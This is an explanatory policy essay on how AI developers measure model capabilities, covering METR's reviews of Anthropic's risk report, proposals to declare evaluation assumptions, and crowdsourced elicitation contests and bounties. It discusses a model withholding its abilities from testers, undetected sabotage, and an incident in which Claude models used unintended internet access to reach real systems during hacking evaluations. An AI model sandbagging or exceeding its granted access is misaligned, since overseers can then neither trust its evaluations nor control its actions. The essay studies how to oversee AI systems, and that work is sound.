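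METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, broadly agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

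Their agreement therefore depends on how well Anthropic had measured what its models could do. A model's intentions matter less if it can't sabotage anything important without being caught, but most of that reassurance is lost if the tests missed part of its ability to do so. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and ran no tests themselves, so their review can't correct for under-elicitation in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact passages, but made no redactions.

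A public contest would be a poor check on this claim, because a model could withhold the ability from every contestant. Fine-tuning would be a better test.

METR had such access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low as of 15 July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the extra access contributed.

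Anthropic relies more on outcomes than on test scores for its full automated-research threshold. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If effective compute increases ninefold in a normal year, it would increase 81-fold in a year at double speed.

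Measuring outcomes partly avoids the elicitation problem, because Anthropic's staff have strong reasons to get the most out of its models at work. But a capability affects outcomes only after staff have learned to use it. If a model could double the speed of research with a scaffold nobody has built yet, the current rate of progress would not reflect that, although Anthropic can also act on the speed it expects.

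### Declaring and justifying assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* proposes that regulators require developers to list and justify each assumption their evaluations depend on. For a current model, these include the assumptions that the developers have thought of all the important threats, chosen valid proxy tasks, and elicited the model adequately. Developers who use today's tests to predict the danger of future models would also have to justify other assumptions, such as that their forecasts are accurate.

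Under this proposal, a developer would have to stop development if the tests found unacceptable danger or if it couldn't justify its assumptions. Poor testing would therefore be a reason to stop. This would reverse the usual incentive, since a developer whose testing is poor may now get a reassuring score and carry on.

However, Barnett and Thiergart thought many of the assumptions could not be justified well in 2024, so their rule, applied strictly, might have halted most frontier development whether or not the models were dangerous. Supporters can reply that halting development is the right response to not knowing. A regulator that disagreed could still require the declarations, and require stronger safeguards where the justifications were weaker.

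A useful declaration about elicitation would have to be specific enough for someone to prove it wrong. "We used state-of-the-art methods" is too vague. A developer could instead state that it spent 400 hours on a named version of the model and that the score had stopped rising at 50 million tokens per task. It could also forecast that another skilled team would not add more than 10 points within a month, which a contest could test.

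### Where a crowd could fit

Crowdsourced elicitation would be easiest to add as a trigger for retesting. A developer would publish its best score $S$ on a set of harmless tasks, along with its allowance $g$ for methods it had not tried. If outsiders using the same model and budget reliably scored above $S + g$, the developer would have to rerun its tests for dangerous abilities with the outsiders' scaffold. With a score of 35 and an allowance of 15, any confirmed result above 50 would trigger a retest.

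A higher score from crowdsourced elicitation should prompt a retest before any decision to strengthen safeguards, because a scaffold that helps on harmless puzzles may add nothing on biological tasks. OpenAI already promises to reassess its evaluations when elicitation techniques improve, and signatories of the EU Code must update their reports when better evaluation methods undermine an earlier assessment. Neither document sets a minimum size for the improvement.

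A contest could also check a score the developer declared in advance. The auditors that companies are hiring under the US accord could hold the in-house agent and its score until the contest ended. A developer with good elicitation would risk little, and if contestants scored much higher than the declared score, the auditor would have a reason to look more closely at the developer's other tests.

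The third possibility is a bounty for raising a model's score that stays open for as long as the model is in use. The current standing programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic pay people to defeat safeguards. A capability bounty would pay people for building a better scaffold, even if the model had never refused the task. A government or a shared industry fund would be a better sponsor than the developer, which may prefer a low score.

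Developers have good reasons to be cautious. If a contest result had automatic consequences, a rival could enter just to trigger a costly retest, and a lucky run could be mistaken for a real improvement. Published scaffolds may also help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that vetting outsiders is difficult, because people can fake credentials and small organisations may lack the staff to meet strict requirements.

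Even professional partners can lose control of a test. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems four times, all in hacking evaluations built by the same partner. The partner told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident because that set left out some transcripts it should have included. Its second search covered about 481 million. The organiser of an open contest might never see most of the transcripts, and so could miss similar incidents.

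None of these policies or laws makes a score from a prize contest or leaderboard count towards a capability threshold. The EU Code comes closest. It lists bug bounties, community-driven evaluations and public leaderboards as examples of how a developer can monitor a model after release, but the developer can choose other methods.

Contest results would be easiest to use under Meta's policy. One of its hacking thresholds is the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network, and a contest organiser could build such a network. A single verified success by any entrant would be strong evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

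Red-team crowds already have a formal role at Anthropic. Its policy includes bug bounties among the protections it promises to maintain or replace with something at least as strong. In February 2026 it also set a goal of building an in-house method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of bug bounty participants combined.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, ahead of its January 2027 target. Anthropic had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties it ran against its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison concerned getting past safeguards, and Anthropic judged the result itself. The company has no equivalent goal for finding out what its models can do with the safeguards off.
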